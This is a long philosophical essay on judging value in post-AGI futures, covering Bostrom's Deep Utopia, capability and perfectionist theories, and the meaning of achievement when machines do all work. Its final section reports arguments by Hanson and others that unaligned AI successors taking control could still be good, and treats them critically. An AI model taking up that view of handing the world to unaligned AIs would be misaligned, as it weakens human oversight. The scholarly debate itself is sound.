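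All of Dot's desires came from her engineer. If that disqualifies them, then nothing she wants matters, and the same would be true of an artificial mind with a much fuller life, one that loved mathematics and had many friends. A theorist could instead ignore where a desire came from and ask whether its owner can examine it and give it up. Dot might fail this test. But an engineer who knew about the test could build a mind that could examine its contentment but would always endorse it. Some theorists would ask what the mind would want after much more learning and reflection, but the engineer might be able to shape that too.

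### What people are able to do

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed an approach that gives less weight to what people have learned to want. Robeyns and Byskov explain in *The Capability Approach* (2025) that capabilities are the things people can do or be if they choose, such as being well nourished, getting married and travelling. Functionings are the capabilities that people have realised. If two women never leave their home town, one because she likes it there and the other because the law forbids it, they have the same functioning but not the same capability. The girl without a school lacks the capability to read, even if she has stopped wanting to.

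The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the capability approach as a flexible framework rather than a precise theory of wellbeing. According to Advicenow's *Capabilities as fundamental entitlements*, Martha Nussbaum thinks it needs a definite list of capabilities because a society can't claim to be just unless it secures certain basic entitlements. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains that she derives her list from human dignity and wants national constitutions to guarantee each item up to a threshold.

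Thresholds are useful in a poor country because they show what to secure first, but they are much less useful in a civilisation rich enough for everyone to have passed them all. A theorist then needs another way to decide whether a galaxy of musicians is better than a galaxy of mathematicians, or whether either is better than leaving the galaxy empty.

Robert Nozick, who devised the experience machine, wanted to leave such choices to the people concerned. In a passage quoted by Essential Scholars (2023), he calls the idea of one best society for everyone "an incredible one". He proposed a framework for utopia in which people may join together to pursue their own visions of the good life but may not impose them on others, according to the definition quoted in Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), calls this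 a "meta-utopia", where people can construct and join many different worlds. The Amish, for instance, choose to live without electricity, though most outsiders think electricity improves their own lives. Essential Scholars sees no reason to forbid such communities as long as they hold nobody captive.

Captivity is harder to recognise when people's desires can be designed. A community could design its children never to want to leave. Nobody would stop them from going, but their designers would have decided before they were born that they would stay. Nozick's framework also gives people no way to compare two futures in which everyone joined their community freely, even if most people in one of them had chosen to sit and watch a lamp.

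### Rank and attention

Positional goods such as rank would stay scarce in a world of material abundance, as Bostrom accepts. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, suggests that human attention and care may stay scarce too, along with energy and land.

Attention could run out quickly. Suppose a million people each want a thousand of the others to listen to them for an hour a day. Together they need a billion hours of listening a day. If they all spent 16 hours a day listening to one performer at a time, they would supply 16 million hours, enough for 16,000 performers. More than 98% of the million people would have no audience.

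When one person satisfies her wish to come first, others who share that wish are left unsatisfied. Holding more kinds of contest could let more people come first in something. People could also build artificial audiences, though these would not satisfy someone who wanted admiration from people free to ignore her. For a preference theorist, the easiest solution may be to remove the desire for rank. A capability theorist can guarantee everyone a fair chance to compete but not the ability to win, even if each person could win if the others didn't try.

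### Measuring value when intelligence is cheap

Economists often judge how well people are doing from prices, wages, output and choices. Ruan argues in the August 2026 preprint that these would be misleading in an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), where AI could do a large share of the valuable cognitive work. A medical discovery might cost almost nothing to copy, so its price could fall close to zero even if it helped millions of people. Wages could collapse if machines took over the work, but people's care for their friends would be worth no less. Output would rise if a paid service replaced help that neighbours used to give for free, even if nobody was better off.

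Economists who rely on revealed preference infer what people want from what they choose. But choices are also misleading, because an AI system could learn to create a desire and then satisfy it very well. Its users' choices would then make the system look highly beneficial.

Ruan's alternative, Flourishing Value Theory, defines an intervention's value as the difference it makes to the lasting capabilities of people and communities to flourish. Evaluators would compare what happens with what would probably have happened otherwise. They would record who gained and who lost in physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, and whether people could still refuse, leave or change their minds. Gains could not make up for pushing anyone below certain floors, which cover basic health and security, freedom from manipulation, protection of minorities from severe harm,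 and the limits of the natural world.

Ruan illustrates this with two imaginary firms that install identical AI systems. Both halve the human hours needed for each unit of output and raise their profits. One lays off workers quickly, monitors those who remain and passes most of the gains to shareholders. The other shares its profits, shortens the working week and involves workers in redesigning their jobs. Conventional financial measures rank the firms about equally, but Ruan's rank the second higher. Ruan builds the second firm's better results into its description, so the example shows how the measures work but does not test them.

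Ruan deliberately gives no equations, leaving formal models and data for later. The preprint leaves the weight of each kind of well-being and the level of each floor to democratic, professional and community decisions that people can contest. Ruan also accepts that some options may have no ranking when there is too little evidence or moral agreement. A government comparing two job programmes can probably accept that, but a theorist comparing a future of close relationships with one of great discoveries may get no answer.

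Critics might still find the theory paternalistic, since it doesn't treat people's choices as decisive. Ruan replies that relying on preferences isn't neutral, because it favours the already wealthy and whatever institutions shaped those preferences. Ruan thinks it is better to make judgements about the good openly so that others can challenge them. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks markets involve no value judgements, but it doesn't show that Ruan's own six kinds of well-being are the right ones.

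Ruan cites Perrier's work on welfare economics when wants are unstable. According to the first of the field's two classic theorems, a competitive market under certain conditions reaches a Pareto-efficient outcome, meaning that nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off. Perrier writes a person's welfare as *W*(*x*, *r*, *s*), where *x* is what she consumes, *r* is her rights over her own choices and *s* is the institutions around her. The theorem still holds if, among other conditions, every way of altering her wants has a price or is governed by a rule. Otherwise a firm could sell a cheap service and quietly reshape its customers' preferences. The customers could then be worse off even though supply matched demand in every market.

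The other theorem says that, under stricter conditions, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. In a June 2026 sequel with the same main title, *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier divides this process into an announcement, a transfer and a trade. If someone manipulates people's wants after the transfer but before the trade, they may no longer choose what the government planned for. The plan can also fail if it depends on a right that no quantity of goods could replace. An AI system might have different preferences in different contexts, with no single ranking that explains all its choices, so somebody would have to supply a rule for which preferences count. Perrier requires the rule to be stable enough for the plan to work, but doesn't say which rule would be right.

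These theorems give little help with Dot. Perrier defines manipulation as changing how an existing agent forms its preferences, which an engineer who builds a new mind does not do. A market full of minds built to want only lamplight, and always slightly more of it, could therefore be efficient. That would not settle whether anyone should have built those minds, because efficiency is defined for a given set of individuals.

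### How human the capabilities are

Although capability theorists don't have to say that everyone should marry or travel, they must say which capabilities matter, because any mind can do countless things, most of them trivial. A civilisation could multiply its citizens' options by offering a billion shades of wallpaper. Yudkowsky warns that some extra options may even do harm.

Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities is clearly about humans. According to Robeyns, her earlier work described them as essential to leading a human life. Levine, in *Introducing the Capabilities Approach*, defends having one list for every culture. He expects people to disagree about what belongs on it, but says they are disagreeing about the human good, and that it makes no sense to call bodily integrity a capability for one people and not for another. This is a strong reply to a government that denies women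 protection on cultural grounds, but it can't settle what matters for a mind with no body. Ruan's theory is also limited to humans and the planet for now, though Ruan would revise it if there were credible evidence that AI systems had welfare of their own. Financial well-being may not even suit humans who no longer need money.

A theorist could write a separate list of capabilities for each kind of mind. The list for a solitary alien might leave out friendship and include long periods without interruption. This accommodates unfamiliar minds better, but it brings back the problem with counting the share of satisfied desires. Someone who could design new kinds of mind could choose one with a very short list, and every member of that kind would then have every capability on it.

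A theory could instead value something more abstract, such as the ability to form aims, pursue them and replace them. This standard is much less specific to humans, and it also excludes Dot, whatever kind of mind she is. But some minds might have no use for changing their aims, and a theorist who thinks they are missing something is still judging them from a human, perhaps specifically liberal, standpoint. Preference theorists assume only that it is good for beings to get what they want, which is a weaker assumption and the reason they can say so little against Dot.

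### Wants and freedoms in the four test futures

Preference theorists would rate the free society highly, but its hundred billion people have many strong wants, and most of those who long for fame or first place will not get it. Capability theorists would rate it higher, because people there may do almost anything that does not harm others. It also comes close to Nozick's framework, provided people can leave one group and join another.

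On an attitude theory of pleasure such as Parfit's, the bliss minds have at least one desire, for the pleasure they feel, and it is always satisfied. They do extremely well if we measure the share of their desires that are satisfied, and could do as well if we measure the strength of those desires. They have hardly any capabilities, since they can't learn anything, meet anyone or change. Robeyns says that capability theorists often need to look directly at functionings for small children and others who can't make responsible choices. The bliss minds' functionings include very little besides feeling pleasure.

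The contented minds satisfy every desire they have, though they would do less well if we counted their satisfied desires or weighed them by strength, unless their makers gave them many desires or intense ones. Asking what they want for their lives as a whole wouldn't reveal a problem, because they would turn down anything larger. A capability theorist might object that they have been wrongly deprived of other lives. But if a larger life is really available and any of them could have it by choosing it, then by Robeyns and Byskov's definition they have that capability and don't use it. The theorist would need to argue that an option isn't real for people whose makers ensured they would never want it.

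The strange minds sometimes fail at projects that matter greatly to them, so they satisfy a smaller share of their desires than the contented minds do. They could still do far better if we count the number or strength of the desires satisfied. Nussbaum's list wasn't written for them, and Ruan's theory doesn't yet cover them. A theorist who values the ability to form and pursue aims would probably welcome their future, but she would first want to know whether one of them could abandon a project after three hundred years and take up something else.

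## Achievement and purpose when no effort is needed

An engineer made Dot want only a lit lamp, and she has one, so she has everything she wants. Anyone who still thinks her life lacks something good needs a standard for what is worth wanting, and an objective list of goods provides one. Thomas Hurka's list in *The Best Things in Life* is pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue and friendship. A rich civilisation could easily supply pleasure. Achievement is harder to supply, because people seem to admire it partly for the effort it takes, and machines could make that effort pointless.

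### Shallow and deep redundancy

Most of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* is about this problem. He calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy" and, as Hammerton reports, considers it relatively superficial. People without jobs could learn to fill their time with hobbies, art, sport, nature and conversation, and Bostrom gives historical precedents for this culture of leisure. According to McCluskey's *Book Review*, he also points out that retirement and the absence of child labour are kinds of unemployment that aren't signs of failure.

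"Deep redundancy" begins when private projects such as exercise, study and parenting lose their point too, though some lose more of it than others. A father who reads his daughter a bedtime story wants her to learn new words and fall asleep, but he also wants to be the one who reads to her. A machine could achieve the first two aims but not the third. Someone who runs only to stay fit has no similar reason to keep running once nanobots can maintain their fitness.

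In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom says that ending present suffering might be reason enough to want such a world, and then adds positive goods to it. He starts with pleasure, which he finds intellectually uninteresting but possibly more important than anything else. Next he gives the pleasure an object, such as beauty, a scientific truth or somebody's goodness, and calls this "experience texture". The inhabitants are still passive, so he adds activities that they pursue for their own sake. Many activities need a goal, and people can adopt "artificial purposes" to supply one, as golfers do. The goal has to include limits on the means, or a player could have a machine put the ball in each hole.

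Some people will want a purpose they didn't invent, and Bostrom thinks other people can provide one. If Ben wants his friend Ann to sing at his wedding, and Ann cares about Ben, she can't send a machine instead. Traditions can also provide purpose, since a community might not accept that a tradition had been kept alive if robots performed its rituals. Bostrom suspects there are many such reasons for acting, including honouring one's ancestors and giving one's life a beautiful shape. He calls them "quiet values" and thinks urgent needs now make them hard to notice.

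Alexander's *Book Review* treats these proposals as answers for people with increasingly strict rules about what counts as cheating, and he finds one of them gimmicky. Suppose Ben edits his mind so that he will be miserable unless Ann climbs Everest. He has done Ann a favour by giving her a real reason to climb. But her climb only prevents a misery that Ben created to give her that reason, so any value in the arrangement must come from the climb itself and from their concern for each other. The wedding is different because Ben wanted Ann to sing anyway. Alexander's example of a grandmother who hoped her descendants would remember her is also different, because she wasn't trying to keep them busy.

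Someone with an even stricter standard might insist on making a new and interesting contribution to many living people's lives. Alexander suspects this would be impossible in utopia, but he adds that most people already live without it.

Even a real purpose might not make a life meaningful. Bostrom discusses the philosopher Thaddeus Metz. In Hammerton's summary, Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that actually produces value. If machines produce all the value, nobody's life can meet that condition. Bostrom replies that people could still love and appreciate the good around them, and develops a theory of meaning on which this can be enough.

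Hammerton's main complaint is that Bostrom neither defends this theory against its rivals nor explains how to weigh meaning against other goods. How we weigh them can change which life we judge better. Suppose a life in utopia scores 95 for pleasure and 5 for meaning, while a life today scores 40 for each. If we add the scores, the utopian life scores higher, by 100 to 80. If we multiply them, on the view that neither good is worth much without the other, today's life scores higher, by 1,600 to 475. Hammerton also regrets that the book has no proper conclusion. He suggests that Bostrom might say he never meant to go deeply into technical value theory. That is a fair defence of an exploratory book, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the two lives.

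McCluskey thinks Bostrom takes the wish for purpose too seriously. Bostrom mentions only briefly that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and McCluskey finds this a stronger answer than Bostrom's main ones. If those cultures are right, people who stopped needing a purpose might lose nothing of value.

### A utopia of games

Golf and climbing Everest are both games by Bernard Suits's definition. He defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles" in *The Grasshopper* (1978; quoted in The Marginalian, 2026), which defends the grasshopper of Aesop's fable, who played all summer while the ant worked. Adding such obstacles would be irrational in most of life, but a game can't exist without them.

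Hurka explains the definition in his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*. A player aims at something that we can describe without mentioning the game, such as standing on top of a mountain. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of getting there, such as taking a helicopter. The player accepts the rules because they make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand only because he can't afford a machine is therefore not playing a game, even though his method is inefficient.

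In Suits's utopia, as Danaher describes it in Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), mind-reading machines build a house as soon as someone wants one. Nobody has to do one thing to get another, so Suits concludes that people would have nothing to do but play games. One of his characters takes up carpentry because building a house by hand needs more skill than ordering one by telepathy. His carpentry is play, even though it looks like work, because he has turned down an easier method for the sake of the activity.

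Suits's conclusion is too strong, because people can listen to music or talk with a friend without overcoming any obstacle. Aristotle might have expected them to spend utopia in contemplation, since he ranked activities that contain their own goal above those that aim at a separate result. A drive to Toronto is over once the driver arrives, whereas someone who has contemplated can carry on contemplating. Hurka accepts that playing games is good in itself but thinks many other activities are just as valuable.

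Yorke argues in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay* that Suits's case fails by its own standards, because it asks us to picture a stage of culture that we can't imagine from our own. Alexander has a similar worry about Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*. After finishing the book, he wasn't sure he could write a story in which the lives of Bostrom's utopians seemed happy and meaningful to an outsider.

### Why difficulty might be good

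Fun theory also values challenge, but Hurka and Gwen Bradford try to explain why overcoming a difficulty should be good in itself. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. The product need not be valuable. Crossing a finishing line, for example, does nobody any good. Tying a shoelace is an achievement for a man with only one arm, though not for most people. Winning the lottery does not count because it takes no competence, but luck can play a part in an achievement, as it did in the development of penicillin.

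Bradford explains the value of achievement through perfectionism, the view that a good life consists in developing and exercising capacities deeply characteristic of human beings, such as rationality. This gives perfectionists a single explanation of why the items on an objective list are good. Knowledge and friendship, for example, are good because people exercise those capacities well in acquiring them. Bradford adds the will to the usual capacities. Difficult tasks exercise the will and competent performance exercises reason, so achievement exercises both.

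A critic might object that washing clothes on a washboard is difficult too, yet nobody with a washing machine has a reason to do it. Bradford thinks washing by hand has some value, but that other achievements and obligations usually matter more. She points out that people bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better, and that hobbies show what people consider worth doing for its own sake. In a post-instrumental world, fewer obligations would compete with washing by hand, but other achievements, such as composing symphonies and climbing mountains, still would.

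Plasticity is a problem for this account. If difficulty depends on how much effort a person has to make, she could improve her life by making herself so clumsy that she struggled to tie her shoes. A poet who wrote her best lines easily would achieve less than one who struggled to write the same lines. We could instead measure difficulty by the effort competitors would need, which would recognize the effortless poet's achievement. But then a feat might stop being an achievement when everyone else upgraded their brains, even if neither the feat nor the person who performed it had changed.

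Hurka relies less on effort. He thinks achievement is the practical counterpart of knowledge. Both match a person's mind to the world, knowledge by fitting her beliefs to the facts and achievement by changing the world to fit her goals. People in the experience machine have neither. Knowledge is better when general principles explain many particular facts, and Hurka thinks achievements are better when many smaller goals serve a larger one.

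He illustrates this with a deliberately artificial scoring system. Each goal a person reaches, other than by luck, is worth one unit, plus one more for every goal she reached as a means to it. Seven unrelated successes are worth 7 units in total. If instead four small goals serve two middle-sized ones, two for each, and those serve a single large one, the small goals are worth 1 each, the middle-sized ones 3 each and the large one 7, for a total of 17.

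Counting only means and ends can produce the wrong score. If each of the seven goals is a means to the next, the total is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7, or 28. Someone who walks down a corridor in a thousand steps, each a means to the next, scores 500,500. Hurka suggests giving little value to a series of similar goals and extra credit for variety and precision. That would deal with both the corridor and Peer's table legs, but a theorist would still have to judge how different two tasks must be to count as varied.

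Hurka finds a further good in games that people play for their own sake. If difficulty is good, it is also good to love it for what makes it good, just as it is good to be pleased by another person's happiness. An amateur golfer who accepts the rules because they make golf hard has both goods, while a professional who plays only for the money has only the difficulty.

Other philosophers doubt that achievement is so central. Tasioulas, in his reply to Hurka, argues that the primary good in playing games is play itself. In *Defending Games*, Nguyen agrees with Suits that a game's value has some special relationship to the struggle, but thinks the struggle can be valuable for many reasons, including achievement, aesthetic experience, education and fitness. Machines could supply education and fitness without any struggle, but could not so easily supply the beauty a player finds in working out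 her own move. On Nguyen's view, that beauty could make a game worthwhile even if winning it was not much of an achievement.

### Climbing a mountain that has a lift

Suppose Rosa wants to reach the top of a mountain. Taking a lift to the summit scores 1 unit on Hurka's system. Climbing scores 17, because she has to complete four small tasks to reach a high camp and cross a ridge, and she must do both to reach the top. If bad luck stops her just below the summit, she loses the 7 units for the main goal and keeps the other 10.

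On another day the lift is broken, and someone at the summit needs medicine. Rosa climbs the same route and saves his life. Hurka thinks a difficult activity is better in itself when it produces something good, even without counting the value of what it produces. This is why we admire Garry Kasparov less than Nelson Mandela, however hard it is to win at chess.

| How Rosa goes up | Units for the process | Further good in the activity |
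|---|---|---|
| By lift | 1 | None |
| On foot by choice, to the top | 17 | She loves the difficulty |
| On foot by choice, stopping just short | 10 | She loves the difficulty |
| On foot with the medicine, because the lift is broken | 17 | She saves a life that would otherwise be lost |

On Hurka's view, a chosen obstacle can therefore give Rosa most of what a real need would. It can even give her something extra, because she wants the chosen climb for its own sake, whereas she might hate every step of the rescue and wish the lift worked. But the chosen climb can't give her the good of providing help that nobody else could have provided. If she carried the medicine on foot while the lift was running, she would only make the patient wait. Nobody could provide such help in Suits's utopia, where pushing a button would cure the patient.

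That doesn't give anyone a reason to break the lift. Hurka compares the missing good to compassion for real pain, which G. E. Moore observed could not exist in the best possible world. He thinks a utopia without needs could still be better on balance than a world with them. This seems right, because the danger to the patient matters more than making Rosa's climb more admirable.

Some climbers might say that a climb counts only if they could die. Alexander likes Bostrom's passing suggestion that people could set aside zones where machines wouldn't rescue anyone. He asks what should happen when someone falls into a crevasse there and begs for help. A safe word would let her change her mind but would also remove some of the danger, and a society would have to decide whether to allow zones without one. Restoring the stakes means letting people come to harm, whereas an obstacle can be restored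 fairly easily through the rules of a game.

Alexander also doubts that sport would survive a full understanding of the body. If a computer could predict from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much she would lift a year later, holding the contest would reveal little. If athletes had robot bodies, the richest might buy the best one. He suggests that people could enter a zone where everyone had a randomly chosen biological body and nobody understood training. In a plastic world, people who want a good game would have to choose limits for the players as well as for the equipment.

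### Staying useful or giving up usefulness

John Danaher's book *Automation and Utopia* compares two responses to automation, which he thinks threatens human achievement as well as jobs. In a cyborg utopia, people integrate themselves with machines to remain useful. In a virtual utopia, they stop trying to be useful and pursue games and other activities in virtual worlds.

Danaher prefers the virtual utopia. According to the Dublin Review of Books, he grants that cyborgs could carry out new kinds of scientific experiment and artistic expression, but thinks they would depend too much on technology and would still have to work, which he considers bad for health and happiness. Vector's *Automation and Utopia* explains that he favours virtual worlds because he expects them to preserve human agency, be stable, accommodate many different utopias, and keep a meaningful connection with the real world.

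Someone who cared most about Rosa's rescue might prefer to be a cyborg, because a cyborg could still meet real needs. But much of the work might not be hers. If a surgeon's implants choose and guide every cut, the patient recovers, but the surgeon may have contributed almost nothing. She could claim the operation as her own only if the implants had become part of her, so that their competence was also hers. In a fully post-instrumental world, machines with no human part would presumably do the job at least as well, so even this cyborg would no longer be needed.

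### Whether an endless life would go stale

A world full of games won't help someone who has grown tired of them all. In a 1973 essay, Bernard Williams discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her at age forty-two for three hundred years. She has become bored, cold and indifferent, and she refuses another dose and dies. Williams argues that anyone who lived long enough would face the same difficulty, whatever their temperament.

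His argument depends on what he calls categorical desires, which give a person a reason to stay alive. A composer who wants to finish a symphony has such a desire. She may also want comfortable shoes, but only if she will be alive to wear them. An endless life would be worth wanting only if she would still be the same person and her life would satisfy the aims that make her want to go on. If her character stays the same, everything that could matter to someone like her will eventually have happened, but if it changes so much that quite different things matter, she has little reason now to look forward to that life.

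The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that people can enjoy many pleasures repeatedly if they space them out. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Bostrom suggests that a person's 162,330th cup of tea, on her 200th birthday, may be worth no less than one she drank a century earlier. The number is one more than the number of table legs Peer had carved in Egan's novel, but tea seems a better thing to repeat, perhaps because nobody expects to learn from it or builds her life around it. Williams could answer that drinking tea gives people little reason to live another century.

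The people Bostrom imagines could also turn to art. Machines could create it faster than anyone could enjoy it, though Bostrom is unsure whether new possibilities would eventually run out. If they did, people could change their standards and learn to enjoy ever finer distinctions. He compares a life that has stopped growing to a kaleidoscope, which follows fixed rules but keeps producing new patterns. People could also delete their boredom, but Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored from having a boring life. Williams similarly thought that boredom could be an accurate response to surroundings that offered little, in which case deleting it would only hide the problem.

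Another reply is that people can change gradually. Suppose Elina keeps 99% of her aims each year. After a century she still has about 37% of the original ones, and after five centuries less than 1%. No single year cuts her off from her past. Children also lose most of their early aims, and nobody thinks they have died. McCluskey expects that he would feel very differently about having a purpose if he lived for millions of years. Williams's objection is stronger against sudden changes, such as Alexander's suggestion of living as Napoleon for a century with little or no memory of one's previous life.

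Even if Williams is right about individuals, his argument has less force when we compare whole futures. If people tired of life after a thousand years, that would be a reason to let them end it then, not to keep their lives as short as ours. New people could take their places and find everything fresh. According to the Dublin Review of Books, Danaher goes further and holds that abolishing death would make life meaningless. Tedium alone isn't enough to support that claim, because people who could live forever might still be free to die.

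### Whether perfectionism fits only humans

Bradford's perfectionism looks parochial because it defines the good by capacities characteristic of human beings. If every mind had to exercise those capacities, an alien could flourish only by being good at what humans are good at. The theory would also be hard to apply to people who kept changing human nature.

A perfectionist could say instead that each kind of being should exercise the capacities characteristic of its kind. This makes it easier for aliens to count as living well, but it does the same for Dot. Her engineer could make a million minds like her, then claim that watching a lamp is characteristic of their kind and that they all do it extremely well.

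The perfectionist could avoid this by valuing certain powers, such as reason and creativity, in any mind that has them. Hurka's scoring system suits this view because it measures how well a mind's goals fit together, whatever they are. But she can then no longer say that reason is valuable because it is part of human nature. Being remarkable doesn't single out reason either, since an octopus's camouflage is as remarkable as human reasoning. If she chooses reason because it leads to knowledge and achievement, she is relying on the list of goods that perfectionism was supposed to explain. She might also still be judging from a human standpoint, even though her theory would have little human content.

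Hurka and Bradford would also disagree about some engineered minds. One such mind might never get tired or tempted, and so never have to force itself to continue. If it spent a century proving a theorem through thousands of varied steps, Hurka's system would give it a very high score. Bradford would find that it exercised reason but hardly any will. Examples drawn from marathons and mountains can't easily show whether the mind lacks something good or only lacks a human weakness. Davis complains in Arena Magazine that Bostrom never explores how anything other than humans would fare, although a perfectly plastic utopia would mostly contain new kinds of being.

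### What the four test futures achieve

The free society offers everything on Hurka's list, and Bradford would say that its parents and keen amateur carpenters live lives of achievement. For Hurka, the value of its scientists' work would depend partly on whether they are still needed. If so, they can have the good of producing benefits that would not otherwise exist, but if machines make every discovery first, they are playing a difficult game, which still has some value.

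The bliss minds have pleasure but none of the other goods on an objective list. Their pleasure isn't about anything, so they also lack the experience texture that Bostrom would add to pleasure. An objective-list theorist could accept that enough pleasure might outweigh the missing goods, but would have to say how much. A perfectionist who gives pleasure no independent weight would think their lives almost worthless, since they exercise neither reason nor will.

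The contented minds complete easy, separate tasks one after another, and the tasks serve no larger goal. A million days of this work would score low on Hurka's system once he discounted repetition. A perfectionist who judged each kind of being by its own characteristic capacities might have to call these minds a success, which is a good reason to reject that version of perfectionism.

On Hurka's account, the strange minds do best if their centuries of work bring together many varied goals. Some of their projects fail, and they then lose the value of the final goal, but what they achieved along the way can still have value. Their ties are neither friendship nor love, so a theorist with a fixed list of goods might not know whether to count those ties. Bradford would also need to find out whether the work is hard for the minds, and a human visitor might be unable to tell even after watching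 one of them work on the same problem for three hundred years.

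## Letting non-human minds set their own values

A human visitor who can't tell whether the strange minds are achieving anything might decide that her opinion shouldn't count for much, because they have their own standards and the future is theirs. Some writers take a similar view of whatever minds come after us, including AI systems that nobody has managed to give human goals. They think a future could be good even if it satisfied few of the values people hold today.

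### Descendants and strangers

Robin Hanson, who criticised the contents of Bostrom's utopia, sets out the case in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He accepts that future AIs will differ from us in many ways. He thinks people fear them because genetic and cultural evolution left humans with a deep fear of powerful strangers who might compete with them. He sees human-level AIs as "literally our descendants" rather than strangers, and argues that natural selection favours creatures that help their descendants, even very different ones.

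Hanson had made a related complaint about the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that if an AI system valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence, we couldn't expect humans to survive in the long run. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson calls this "an unhealthy obsession with foreigner values". He says our distant ancestors feared strangers because their ways of keeping the peace worked only among people who looked, talked and acted like them. As his title suggests, he would rather we aimed for peace with beings unlike us than for agreement.

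In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz presents an exchange about how values change. One speaker, Robin, says that farming taught people hierarchy and obedience, and that they have partly returned to foragers' ways as they have grown richer. His only confident prediction is that our descendants will suit their circumstances. Another speaker, Katja, would accept some changes, such as liking different foods, so long as she still valued eating food she liked. She worries about AIs that just want to make a profit, and Robin answers that people already want that. But people who want profit usually want to spend it on something, while an AI might keep accumulating it with nobody left to spend it.

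Hanson's appeal to natural selection is the weakest part of his case. *Are AIs really our descendants? (2024)*, a post on a blog about memetics, argues that he misses the basic distinction between inheriting genes and inheriting ideas. Unlike a daughter, an AI system has none of its predecessors' genes, though it can inherit people's ideas by learning from what they have written. Even if AIs were our descendants in every sense, natural selection is no guide to what is good. A couple who choose to have no children are not making a moral mistake, even if a large family would spread their genes more widely.

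His point about history is better. Much about us would have horrified our ancestors, as it horrified the Benjamin Franklin Yudkowsky imagined, though few people now think they would have been entitled to prevent it. But people before and after those changes had much the same bodies and emotions. One reader of Hanson's blog asks him about a future with no humans left, in which automated factories build self-driving cars. Its inhabitants might have no values at all, rather than unfamiliar ones.

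*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* defends AI successors without relying on ancestry. An AI is unaligned, roughly, if it isn't trying to do what people want it to do. The post argues that low opinions of such AIs often come from "a stereotyped image of what unaligned AIs might be like", usually the paperclip maximiser, and cites a Twitter poll in support. The poll is weak evidence, and a belief with a dubious origin can still be true. But anyone who thinks nearly all unaligned AIs would create worthless futures needs an argument that also covers AIs less peculiar than the paperclip maximiser.

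Doubts about whether an AI is conscious may not give a total utilitarian reason to prefer a future shaped by humans. Suppose humans are certainly conscious and a particular kind of AI has a 70% chance of being conscious. If a conscious AI would produce as much wellbeing as humans from the same resources, the AI's future is worth 70% as much in expectation. To close the gap, the AI would have to produce about 1.43 times as much wellbeing as humans if it is conscious. It might do so, because its mind could be more efficient and most humans don't devote their resources to maximising wellbeing. This assumes that the AI would use its resources to create wellbeing, but a conscious AI might prefer to build factories.

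### Which AIs would make good successors

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, treated the matter as an open moral question in a 2018 post, which *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* later analysed. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If the aligned future is worth 1 and extinction 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor's future must be worth at least that much.

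Christiano guessed that the flourishing of unaligned AIs might recover 25% of the expected value that people would lose by building them, but he said further thought could take the figure down to zero or above 90%. An average of 25% could mean that every unaligned AI would create a future with a quarter of the lost value, in which case none would be a good successor. It could also mean that a quarter of them would recover all of the value and the others none, and then it would be extremely important to tell them apart.

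Christiano distrusts the feeling that we should be happy for AI systems whatever they do. People who have it tend to picture the systems as children, spreading through the universe and making their own strange kind of art. He finds it just as realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo doing the same in pursuit of its own strange version of profit. Companies may also learn to build AI systems that evoke sympathy, and then anybody who questioned those systems would look like a monster.

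Christiano therefore separates caring about an AI's welfare from being happy with what it chooses to do. When a commenter proposed studying consciousness to find out which futures would contain good experiences, Christiano replied that the AI's preferences seemed far more important than its experiences. An AI might happen to want objects that turned out to be conscious and enjoyed themselves. He doubts this would produce much value, because nobody would be trying to make their experiences good.

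His case for accepting some unaligned minds begins with the golden rule. He wants to help people who can offer him nothing, largely because he would want their help if he were in their position, and he feels much the same about aliens. He develops the idea with a plan he admits is insane. A civilisation simulates a planet, waits for intelligent life to evolve there, and hands over the real world to the simulated creatures shortly before they reach its own level of maturity. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its home and receive another from whoever was simulating it, and none would need to take the 10% risk of extinction.

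A ruthless civilisation could keep its own planet and take somebody else's as well. Christiano's simulators would guard against this by testing their creatures and releasing only those willing to make the same bargain. If one civilisation in ten were willing, the simulators would have to run about ten simulations to find one. A commenter pointed out that a perfectly simulated civilisation uses less computing power than its simulators, and any civilisation it simulates uses even less, so control could only pass to smaller and smaller civilisations. To avoid this, the simulators would have to predict what aliens would do without simulating them fully, which might be as hard as aligning an AI.

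The plan is useful even if nobody could carry it out, because it describes a mind with no human ancestry that Christiano might trust with the universe. He doubts that small details of a civilisation's origins, such as a planet 10% smaller than ours, would make much moral difference. But his imagined creatures evolved as we did and have passed a test of whether they would cooperate, so the argument gives much less reason to trust an AI that a company has trained to make money. Christiano would still prefer an aligned AI to a probably good successor, because an aligned AI would give people time to think before making an irreversible choice.

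### Norms from elsewhere in the cosmos

If neither humans nor their AI systems are reliable judges, other minds might be. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) uses "cosmic host" for whatever beings' preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be galactic civilisations, superintelligences, gods, or the creators of a simulation we live in. He thinks a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite and so contain infinitely many advanced civilisations. Its members might share norms because advanced societies tend to develop in similar ways, or because they have found it useful to cooperate. Civilisations that could never meet might still cooperate by modelling one another's choices.

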